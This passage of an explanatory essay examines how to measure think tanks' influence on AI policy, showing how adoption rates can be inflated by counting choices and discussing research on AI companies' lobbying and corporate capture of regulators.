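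A citation doesn't show why an official used a document. A committee may cite a report because it changed members' minds, or because it supports a decision they had already made. Some committees cite a report to reject it.

### Three candidates out of twenty

A high adoption rate can be weak evidence of influence. In a hypothetical case, a think tank sends a ministry 20 recommendations on AI security. Two years later, 8 of them are government policy, and the think tank reports a 40% success rate. But 5 of the 8 were already in pending bills when its report came out, so the report could have introduced at most 3 of the 20 ideas, or 15%.

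The think tank may still have helped the five bills to pass, but it would need separate evidence of this, such as an amendment that a legislator made after a briefing. Its claim would also be stronger if it had suggested the ideas to the sponsors before they wrote the bills. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) counts 277 unfinished recommendations. Recent bills would fully or partly address 103 of them if they passed, and some of the sponsors may have got the idea from GAO.

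The remaining three recommendations need checking too. Suppose that several other advisers also proposed the first, as probably happened with some of the matched proposals in the White House's 2025 AI plan. Suppose also that the ministry adopted the second a week after a serious cyberattack, and that the third became a regulation that copies an unusual definition from the think tank's report. Only the third is good evidence of influence, and even there the copying proves only where the wording came from, as with California's AI law.

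The think tank can also raise its score without any change in what the ministry does. It could split each of the eight adopted recommendations into two when it counts its successes. It could also have worded some of the others more softly. Suppose four of the twelve failures had asked the ministry to "consider" a rule rather than make one, and the ministry had held a meeting about each. The table shows the effect.

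| How the think tank counts | Successes | Recommendations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Splits the eight successes in two | 16 | 28 | 57% |
| Softens four of the failures | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| Does both | 20 | 28 | 71% |
| Leaves out successes that were already in bills | 3 | 20 | 15% |

Partial credit has a similar effect, and real advisers use it openly. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that Congress and agencies had "fully or partially" addressed 77% of its 2,148 recommendations on duplication and costs, and had fully addressed 72%. GAO publishes both figures, so readers can use the stricter one, but an adviser could publish only the higher figure without lying.

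All of these scores also count every recommendation equally. A single adopted recommendation that requires developers to isolate their model weights may matter more than nineteen awareness campaigns. An adviser that wants a high score therefore has a reason to recommend measures that are easy to adopt, such as the campaigns.

Some advisers reject adoption as the main test. At the conference where King told his story, speakers from four think tanks argued for a broader view of influence. On Think Tanks suggests measures such as trust, coalitions and changes in public debate. It also points out that ideas can resurface years after publication, and a count after two years would miss these. But trust and coalitions are easy for advisers to claim and hard for anyone else to check, so those measures alone would rarely show that an adviser had failed.

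### Influence from AI companies

Officials who receive advice on AI also hear from the companies it would affect. *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, from the University of Edinburgh, describes research on "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to serve companies' interests instead of the public's. Academics at Edinburgh and three other universities examined 100 news stories published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that matched 27 known patterns of capture.

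One of the most common patterns was trying to shape what officials believe, often by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. Another was breaking laws on competition, privacy, copyright or employment, or interpreting them in contentious ways. The academics also recorded large political donations and former policymakers who went to work for AI companies.

The 249 cases can't show how often companies got their way. Many are attempts at influence, and the academics did not claim to have shown that these attempts caused citizens to lose power. News coverage of major summits also probably contains an unusual amount of lobbying. The argument that a rule would slow innovation may be sincere, or even correct. A think tank with no company funding might make the same argument, so it doesn't by itself show that a company has captured anyone.

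The research still bears on how to judge advisers, because a recommendation can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. An adviser who had proposed the 90 days of government access in the draft of Trump's 2026 order would count the 30 days in the final version as a failure or a partial success. That result would not show that the advice was unpersuasive, because technology executives had campaigned against the draft. Conversely, if a developer and a think tank both ask for a measure and the government adopts it, officials may have been listening only to the developer. An adviser has a much better claim to influence when officials adopt a measure that companies opposed.
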